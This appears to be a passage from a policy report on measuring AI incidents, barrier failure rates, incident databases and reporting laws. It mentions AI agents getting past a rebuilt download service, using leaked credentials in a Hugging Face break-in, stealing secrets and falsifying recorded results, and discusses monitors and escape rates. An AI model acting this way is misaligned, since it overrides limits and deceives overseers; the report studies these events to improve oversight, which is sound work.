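A company would need two things to score AI near misses as the NRC scores reactor faults: an agreed counterpart to core damage, such as a leak of customers' data, and a failure rate for each barrier against it. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a week, and one task in 100,000 includes an attempt to send private data outside, for an average of ten attempts a week. A network filter normally blocks 99% of these attempts, but somebody switches it off by mistake for a week, and nothing leaks. If a monitor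 misses 10% of attempts and staff fail to catch 20% of the missed attempts in time, the expected number of leaks that week is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 18%. With the filter on, that chance would have been 0.2%.

But staff may look only at what the monitor flags, in which case they would catch none of the attempts it misses. The expected number of leaks would then be 1, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. An event tree that treated the two barriers as independent would understate the danger by more than a factor of three.

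Reactor operators also have much better data on their barriers. They test emergency generators every month, and the NRC's models include the share of time a generator is out for maintenance or testing, about 1.5%. Bouke found that few agent evaluations score blocked attempts separately from successful ones, without which nobody can calculate how often a barrier holds. The rates would also go out of date with each new AI model.

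Agents can fail together in a way that pumps cannot, because one agent can find a way past a barrier and tell the others. To score the attempts that OpenAI's rebuilt download service rejected on 6 July 2026, an analyst would have needed to know the probability that the agents would find another route, as they soon did. OpenAI could have estimated that probability by running copies of the agents together against a sealed copy of the rebuilt service and counting how often any of them got out.

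## The AI Incident Database on self-driving cars and deepfakes

Nuclear regulators can score near misses because plants have to report their failures. Most companies that use AI report to nobody, so people who want to know whether a type of AI harm is growing often use lists compiled from the news. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, a public online archive. It rarely has enough detail to show when a single episode became unstoppable, but researchers have used it to argue that the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people made with AI) has passed a point of no return.

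### What the database contains

In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors group the reports about one event into a single incident. The editors check what the sources allege but do not investigate every claim. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that the database had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions, and most of them send in articles they happen to read instead of searching for incidents.

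The rule for near harm leaves out many near misses. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. An AI agent's blocked attempts to exceed its limits would therefore mostly be missing from the database, although they show how often the agent tries.

Each incident has one date. Editors use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, otherwise the date harm first occurred, and failing that, the date of a lawsuit or the first news report. Some harms have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the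 algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.

### Episodes that never became news

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event has to pass six filters to reach the database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If each filter removes a fifth of the events that reach it, 26% get through all six, and if each removes half, fewer than 2% do.

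Statisticians call this kind of loss truncation. A censored episode has an incomplete record, while a truncated one has no record at all, and nobody knows how many are missing. When a monitor interrupted 60 of 100 agent runs, the operator knew how many outcomes were missing and could calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of harm. If only the ten harmful runs had made the news, a reader could not tell whether they came from 20 runs or a million.

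The missing episodes also differ from the recorded ones. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is very likely to get through all six filters. A credit-scoring program that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, even if it harms far more people.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, from several places, between July 2014 and February 2025. The data they used had 793 reports of collisions involving self-driving cars in California alone. Even if all 75 incidents were Californian collisions, the database would include only about one in ten of those reported.

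Where no such official list exists, a second unofficial one can help estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose that one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 appear in both. The first database contains 30 of the second one's 50, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100, and 20 incidents are in neither database.

This calculation assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. The obvious database to compare with the AI Incident Database is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, but both rely mainly on news reports. An event that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both, so the estimate would be too low. The monitor also automatically groups articles in four-day windows, which can split one event into several incidents.

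### Late reports and late discoveries

Some incidents are missing only because nobody has reported them yet. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and a report. Their fitted delay curve has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of that average.

Reporting delays make the latest months look safer than they were. Analysts correct for this with a method called nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate the share of reports that have arrived so far. If only a fifth of incidents are usually reported by this point, the analyst multiplies last month's count by five. Two reported incidents become an estimated ten, and one more report would raise the estimate to 15. Analysts estimate the delays from reports that did arrive, so nowcasting cannot account for incidents that nobody will ever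 report.

Failures can also be discovered late. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The share among all failures is probably higher, because the sample excludes undiscovered failures.

### Counts without exposure

Even a complete and timely count would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

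recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If the incident count doubles, people may be using the system twice as much, each use may be twice as dangerous, or journalists may be twice as interested. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies testing in California have to report their mileage. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 database incidents by the 23.4 million miles these cars drove between December 2020 and November 2024, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, which they take as a sign that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The fall is too uncertain to support that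 conclusion, because even with no real trend, chance would produce an apparent trend at least this large about 27% of the time. Also, all the miles were driven in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

### Comparing the database with California's collision reports

California's collision reports can be used to test the database. A company that tests self-driving cars there must report any collision to the state within ten days, separately from its disengagement reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the database with the collision reports month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports.

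The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in collisions that the database counts could account for, only about 1.5%. Allowing two months for news coverage to appear raised the correlation to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

The researchers also assigned each month to one of six phases, adapted from the way health agencies track epidemics. The phases range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "endemic", meaning persistently common, with separate versions for harms that safeguards have reduced. A fixed rule picks the phase from the month's count and the recent trend. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

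kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This test is partly unfair to the database, which had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rule assigned those months to the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which never applied to the collision reports, so the two records could not have agreed. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is better than chance but still poor.

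The length of the comparison period is also unclear. January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, but Abraham and colleagues report 85. If they included collision reports up to January 2026, they may have counted the last 11 months as free of incidents only because their database sample had ended.

Some disagreement between the two records is unavoidable, because the database includes incidents from outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising. The records can also move in opposite directions. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none, while incidents in the database rose over the next six months. Someone relying on the database could have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

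### How changepoint detection works

The researchers also looked for dates at which each record changed level. Changepoint detection divides a series into segments, each with its own average, and chooses the breaks that minimise this total:

squared distances from the segment averages + penalty × number of breaks

Without the penalty, the best fit would put a break between every two consecutive months with different counts. Suppose the monthly counts are 1, 2, 1, 2, 5, 6, 5 and 6. Their average is 3.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 34. A break after the fourth month gives averages of 1.5 and 5.5 and reduces the sum by 32, to 2, so the method adds the break if the penalty is less than 32. Another break would reduce the sum by at most 0.33, so with a penalty of 3 the method stops at one break.

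With a penalty of 2.43, Abraham and colleagues found three breaks in the database and five in the collision reports:

| Break | Database | Collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | | Yes |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | | Yes |
| October 2022 | Yes | |
| August 2023 | | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Two of the database's three breaks match, which looks like stronger evidence than the correlation, but two or more matches would happen by luck about a quarter of the time because the software seems to have had so few dates to choose from. Every date in the table is a multiple of five months after January 2019, which can hardly be a coincidence and suggests that the software considered only every fifth month as a possible break. This restriction also means that each date could be wrong by a few months.

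### What the researchers learned by reading the reports

People can learn more from the database by reading its reports than by counting them. Abraham and colleagues argue that a panel of experts could do this, and demonstrate it with their own reasoning. They set aside the Tesla incidents, and almost all the remaining ones were in California. They then assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that collisions depend mainly on how much the cars drive. On that assumption, the important dates are those when a company started or stopped operating large numbers of cars.

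The reports give three such dates: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first notable crash in San Francisco in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash that led Cruise to withdraw. The last two mark the start and end of the period when the collision reports show the highest risk. The nearest breaks in those reports are December 2021 and August 2023, so the two dates are about six months and two months late.

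The result is encouraging but weak, since the researchers already knew the industry's history and had seen the collision data. Experts who knew neither would provide a better test. The reasoning also assumes an answer to the most important question, whether the cars were becoming more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning identifies changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how risky the cars were.

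### Whether deepfakes shifted for good in March 2022

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and concluded that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, a change they call irreversible.

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star, much like a bookmark, and the researchers halved each star's value every 24 months to account for ageing software. This measures GitHub users' interest in free software. It leaves out commercial services for cloning voices or swapping faces, as well as scammers who use a program without giving it a star.

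The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the number of incidents from this exposure estimate, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curve for growth over time. They measure excess risk as the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted incidents. Because the prediction already includes growth, the measure shows whether incidents exceeded the expected trend, not how common they were.

They looked for breaks in this measure and counted a segment as high-risk if its average was at least 0.14 standard deviations above the mean. The result depends on the penalty for each break:

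| Penalty | Period | Incidents per month | Excess risk, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 3.0 | July 2020 – February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| 3.0 | March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |
| 1.0 | March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| 1.0 | October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
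| 1.0 | February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

The main analysis uses the penalty of 3.0. With the lower penalty, the rise comes in January 2023 and the risk falls back below the threshold in February 2025. Every penalty the researchers tried from 1.0 to 2.5 gave five segments, and every one from 3.0 to 7.5 gave three, so 3.0 is the lowest they tried that supports an unbroken 43 months. They prefer three segments because that result holds across a wider range of penalties. This is a reasonable way to choose a summary, but it does not show that the fall in 2025 wasn't real.

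Incidents were still rising in 2025, reaching 13.2 a month, the most of any segment, even as the excess risk fell. The model had predicted about that many. Abraham and colleagues say they do not know whether the danger per use had returned to normal or the exposure estimate had grown faster than the incidents.

The claim of 43 consecutive months also relies on the segment's average. When the researchers grouped individual months by risk and trend, 13 of the 43 fell into low-risk groups.

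Their other sensitivity checks mostly support a rise at some point. When they changed how quickly GitHub stars lose value, incidents still went from below to above the model's predictions, but the date of the break was less stable. It fell in February 2022 with half-lives of six and 12 months, and in September 2021 with a half-life of 24 months, although 24 months is also the setting in the main analysis. All the breaks again fall on a five-month grid.

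The check on the threshold adds little. The result is the same for any threshold between −0.05 and +0.43, but those are the averages of the first and last segments, so any threshold between them must put one segment below and the other above.

The proposed cause is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have come out in 2023. Those release dates would fit the later break in January 2023 better, although that break would also come before both releases.

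### What 43 months without a return can show

Suppose that the risk really did stay high for 43 months. An original calculation, using the formula for failed restarts, shows how much this says about the future. If the risk has the same chance of returning to its old level every month, the highest chance still compatible with 43 months of no return, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 6.7%

A high-risk period with about a 7% chance of ending each month would last about 14 months on average. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a permanent change from one that usually ends in a little over a year but happened to last longer. Ruling out even a 1% monthly chance of ending would take 299 months, or almost 25 years.

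The calculation assumes that the chance of a return is constant and that the months are independent. But new laws or better detection software could raise that chance, and better deepfake tools could lower it. The 43 months may also amount to fewer than 43 independent tests, because the method placed the break where a run of high months began, so the first few were bound to be high.

Abraham and colleagues used three models to forecast the number of incidents over the following 12 months. The models predict 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. The lowest forecast would be a large fall, to well under half the average since March 2022.

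Abraham and colleagues offer a better argument for irreversibility because it concerns what people could do in response. After the Tempe crash, Uber could take its cars off the road, but nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. This is a good reason to think that banning the software would fail, but not that every other response would fail. They recommend acting through companies that host the software or sell computing power. If that could bring the risk back down, deepfakes have not passed a point of no return when those measures are counted among the available responses.

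The researchers also compared the three months before each of 22 policies and other events with the three months after. They found a large fall in risk after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, and little sign that later international agreements worked. But in 2020 the database gained only about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so the comparison depends on one or two incidents, which is too few to show that TikTok's rules worked.

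### Classifying trends and abstaining

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more modest use of incident data. They compare two periods, usually consecutive years, and ask only whether exposure and harm per exposure went up or down. The analyst first writes down exactly who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The answer then falls into one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
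|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence does not establish a trend's direction, the analyst calls the trend unclassifiable. The number of real cases in the incident database gives only a minimum for the amount of harm. This is a sensible use of truncated data because the minimum remains correct even if missing episodes make it less informative.

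Their main example concerns people in the United States who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents in the database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their rule requires at least three in each period to show a trend from the database alone, so they looked for other sources.

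OpenAI had published figures on its own users. About 0.15% of those active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations of this kind, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these rates to all the main chatbots and combined them with estimates of the number of American users:

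| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The trend therefore counts as "mitigating", although the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this label can apply while total harm is large and growing, and say that readers should always see the estimates behind it.

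They also ran simulations in which each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. Their tool gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. In a separate calculation for this report, using the same assumptions, the share of bad responses fell in about 82% of simulations. The tool's 58.6% is lower because it moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulations differ in direction, so its weights are not simple probabilities.

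The simulations do not account for the bigger uncertainty. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of users largely cancels out of that share. The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If those tests do not reflect real conversations, or if other companies' chatbots improved less, the trend could be wrong even if the user numbers are accurate.

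The same method gives a clearer result with better data. For self-driving cars, the researchers used crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator NHTSA. The number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, and the weight on "mitigating" was 91%.

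Mengesha and colleagues draw no conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes, because they found no reliable count of how many people encountered them. Scammers do not declare their attempts, and few people report one that failed. The database had 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025, and complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. The researchers think scam attempts probably grew even faster, which would mean each attempt had become less likely to succeed.

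## What incident-reporting rules require companies to record

Mengesha and colleagues got their clearest result for self-driving cars, because US companies have to report crashes. The European Union and California now require reports about other AI systems, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these rules require companies to give the date and say what happened. To work out when a failure became unavoidable, an investigator also needs to know what people tried, when they tried it and whether it worked.

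### Who has to report, and how soon

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

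California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
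- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York has since amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The federal rule for cars is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which covers self-driving cars and those with advanced driver assistance.

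| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force |
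| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| NHTSA's order | Crash on a public road with the automation on at any time from 30 seconds before | 5 days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for others | In force until April 2028 |

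The status of Article 73 is confusing because the EU changed its timetable in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the obligations for many high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so formally it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has nothing to report.

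California and New York count their reporting deadlines from different moments. California gives companies 15 days from when they discover the incident (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. A company that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could therefore meet New York's deadline and miss California's.

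New York's version may also change soon. Davis Polk notes that the state office in charge can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, and the Trump administration wants one federal framework to replace the state laws.

### What the reports contain

| Rule | Do near misses count? | Times and logs | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | Details of the incident; automatic logs once the high-risk rules apply | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
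| EU, Article 55 | Only as patterns linked to a serious incident | Start and end dates, chain of events | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Only some cases of deception | Date | State emergency office; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Date | A new state office |
| NHTSA's order | No | Whether the automation was on; which recordings exist | The public, except for up to three fields |

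California and New York require the same four items in an incident report. IRMI lists them for New York as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A single date is a poor fit for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, for which OpenAI could have given 26 May, when its agents first used leaked credentials, or 11 July, the date of the first theft of secrets. Estimating the latest useful alert required the clock times of the theft, a later alert and the start of the shutdown, none of which a company has to report.

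It is also doubtful whether the break-in would count as a critical safety incident in California. No reports describe anybody being hurt, so it would have to qualify as deception of the developer. Some agents did falsify their recorded results, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

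Reports under Article 55 are the most detailed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says the form follows the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Besides the items in the table, the code requires a root-cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed. An honest account of the chain of events could contain enough detail to date a point of no return, but companies don't have to record when each step happened. For high-risk systems, the European Commission published a draft form and guidance in September 2025 but does not appear to have published a final version.

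Even a time that is correct to the minute is too imprecise to show when a car crash became unavoidable, because the last chances to avoid the crash in Tempe all fell within seconds of the impact. NHTSA's form does include which data are available, so the report is more useful for helping its investigators identify which recordings to request than as evidence itself.

### Why successful rescues are missing

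The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered incidents that "might have led" to serious harm as well as those that did. The final Act dropped those words. The definition is narrower still because a disruption of infrastructure must be "irreversible". If an AI system shuts down part of a power grid, the outage counts as a disruption of infrastructure under Article 73 only if engineers fail to restore the grid, though it may count for another reason, such as a death.

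NHTSA's order also leaves out near misses. A crash counts if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot avoid reporting by handing control to the driver at the last moment. If the driver takes over and no crash follows, the order does not require a report.

If a record contains only failed rescues, every rescue looks hopeless. The earlier example used six invented takeovers to estimate the point of no return when another car cuts in. Three avoided a collision and three, at 0.9, 1.8 and 2.1 seconds, did not. The estimated share of episodes past the point of no return at 0.9 seconds was one-third using all six takeovers, but it is 100% from 0.9 seconds onwards if only the three collisions are recorded. A safety driver who believed the second estimate would see no reason to intervene after the first second, although half of the six takeovers succeeded.

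California's fourth kind of incident is the main exception because a developer must report serious deception even if it causes no injury. This category still excludes most blocked attempts.

### The minimum record and what it omits

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* proposes a minimum record for incidents with AI agents, based on Bouke's audit of what published reports leave out. Each report would state:

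- whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it
- why the barrier let the action through, for example because of a leaked password
- how many agents took part and how they communicated
- the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure

A separate log would have one row per attempt, showing whether a barrier blocked it, whether the agent tried to stop, whether the system let the agent stop, and whether a monitor ended the run. None of the five rules requires all of this. In Bouke's audit, only one of 22 incident reports made clear whether the agent had a way to stop, and most of the reports about evaluations gave no detection date.

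The proposed log would be enough to estimate how often agents escape, but often not enough to date a point of no return. It records attempt numbers instead of clock times, so an analyst could not compare the agent's speed with the time staff need to respond. It also does not separately record each step people took to regain control. If an engineer cuts an agent's network access, revokes its password, and then shuts down the server, the first two steps may be the best evidence of when recovery stopped being possible.

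Suppose the engineer in the deleted-database example at the start of this report tries to restore the backup at 09:05 the next morning and fails. If the entry records only "restore failed", it shows that the backup became unusable at some point in the 19 hours since the deletion. If it also records that a scheduled job overwrote the backup at 18:00, it shows exactly when restoring the database from that backup became impossible.

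A useful record would list every attempted intervention, including successful rescues, with the time somebody decided on it, the time it took effect, its result and the reason for any failure. It would also give the time of each alert and who saw it, because OpenAI's leaders had not heard about the earlier warnings when they restarted their tests. Finally, it would give the time of each harm.

If no one tried to intervene, only a replay can show whether an intervention would have worked. A replay requires a saved state, which includes the agent's files, messages, permissions and remaining budget, the exact version of the model, and the position in any sequence of random numbers. The company would need saved states from several moments in the run, because the point of no return may have come long before the end. Alternatively, it could keep a complete list of commands and rebuild the states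 from it, as Shen and colleagues did.

European law comes closest to requiring companies to save the state of a stopped run. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The July amendments, published on EUR-Lex, also let the AI Office order a company to keep all the data the office considers necessary to check compliance. But that power covers only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model, and an order comes too late if the company deletes its test containers at the end of each run. A better rule would make companies save the state automatically whenever a monitor or a person stops a run for safety reasons.

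### What aviation learned about near misses

Aviation collects reports of near misses by protecting the people who submit them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA removes names before it shares the report. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

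Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that a single system rarely works both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine don't report incidents. They suggest separate systems for each purpose. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

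More than one report of the same event can help. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. But NHTSA found that duplicate reports from car companies added little and sometimes caused confusion, so it now generally requires only one company to report each crash. The difference may be that a controller and a pilot see different things, while a carmaker and its software supplier often rely on the same data.

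The same study estimated that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. That rate is high, but a strike often leaves damage or remains, whereas a near miss may leave no trace except in a pilot's memory. People are also more likely to report a frightening near miss than an easily corrected one.

In an invented example, pilots have 100 near misses with less than two seconds to spare and 100 with more than ten. If they report 80% of the narrow escapes and 20% of the others, 80 of the 100 reports describe narrow escapes, though these make up only half of the near misses. If a promise of confidentiality raises the reporting rates to 90% and 60%, narrow escapes account for 90 of 150 reports, or 60%. The bias is smaller, but the number of reports has risen by half even though flying is no more dangerous. AI companies could avoid some of this bias by having software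 log every blocked attempt automatically and submitting the whole log, not just the cases that alarmed them.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to date a point of no return. To protect reporters, NASA's public database gives only the month of each event and a six-hour block of the day. AI companies could publish elapsed times instead. For example, a company could report that staff took 40 minutes to respond to an alert and that the agent escaped after 25, which would provide the timing needed without identifying anyone.

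### Objections from companies

Companies object to the burden of reporting. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that its crash reports take the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous order. The current figure equals about ten full-time jobs across all the companies, at 2,000 hours per person. Part of the reduction came from giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The one-day deadline had required staff to be available at weekends, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Saving evidence immediately matters more for dating a point of no return than reporting it immediately, and software can do the saving. Storage could still be expensive for agents that run for weeks.

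NHTSA lets companies ask it to withhold from the public the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that this can hide critical details. The written account matters most because it may be the only public record of the order of events. NHTSA could require speeds and elapsed times in separate public fields, which would reveal little about how the software works.

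A record of missed chances also creates legal risk, because it could be used in court to show that staff saw an alert in time and did nothing. The Commission's form for general-purpose models states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure companies a little, but someone suing them could still use the facts in a report. Aviation addresses this risk by limiting penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a company with billions in revenue deserves the same leniency as a pilot, particularly when outsiders were harmed.

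Saved states are also a security risk, since they may contain stolen passwords or working methods for breaking into other companies. One solution is to keep the saved state at the company and bring investigators to it. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can already inspect premises and appoint independent experts. The experts could replace real passwords with dummy ones, rerun the agents in a sealed copy and publish only how often each response worked. Agents might behave differently if they noticed the change, so the experts would first need to check that the copies usually act as the originals did.
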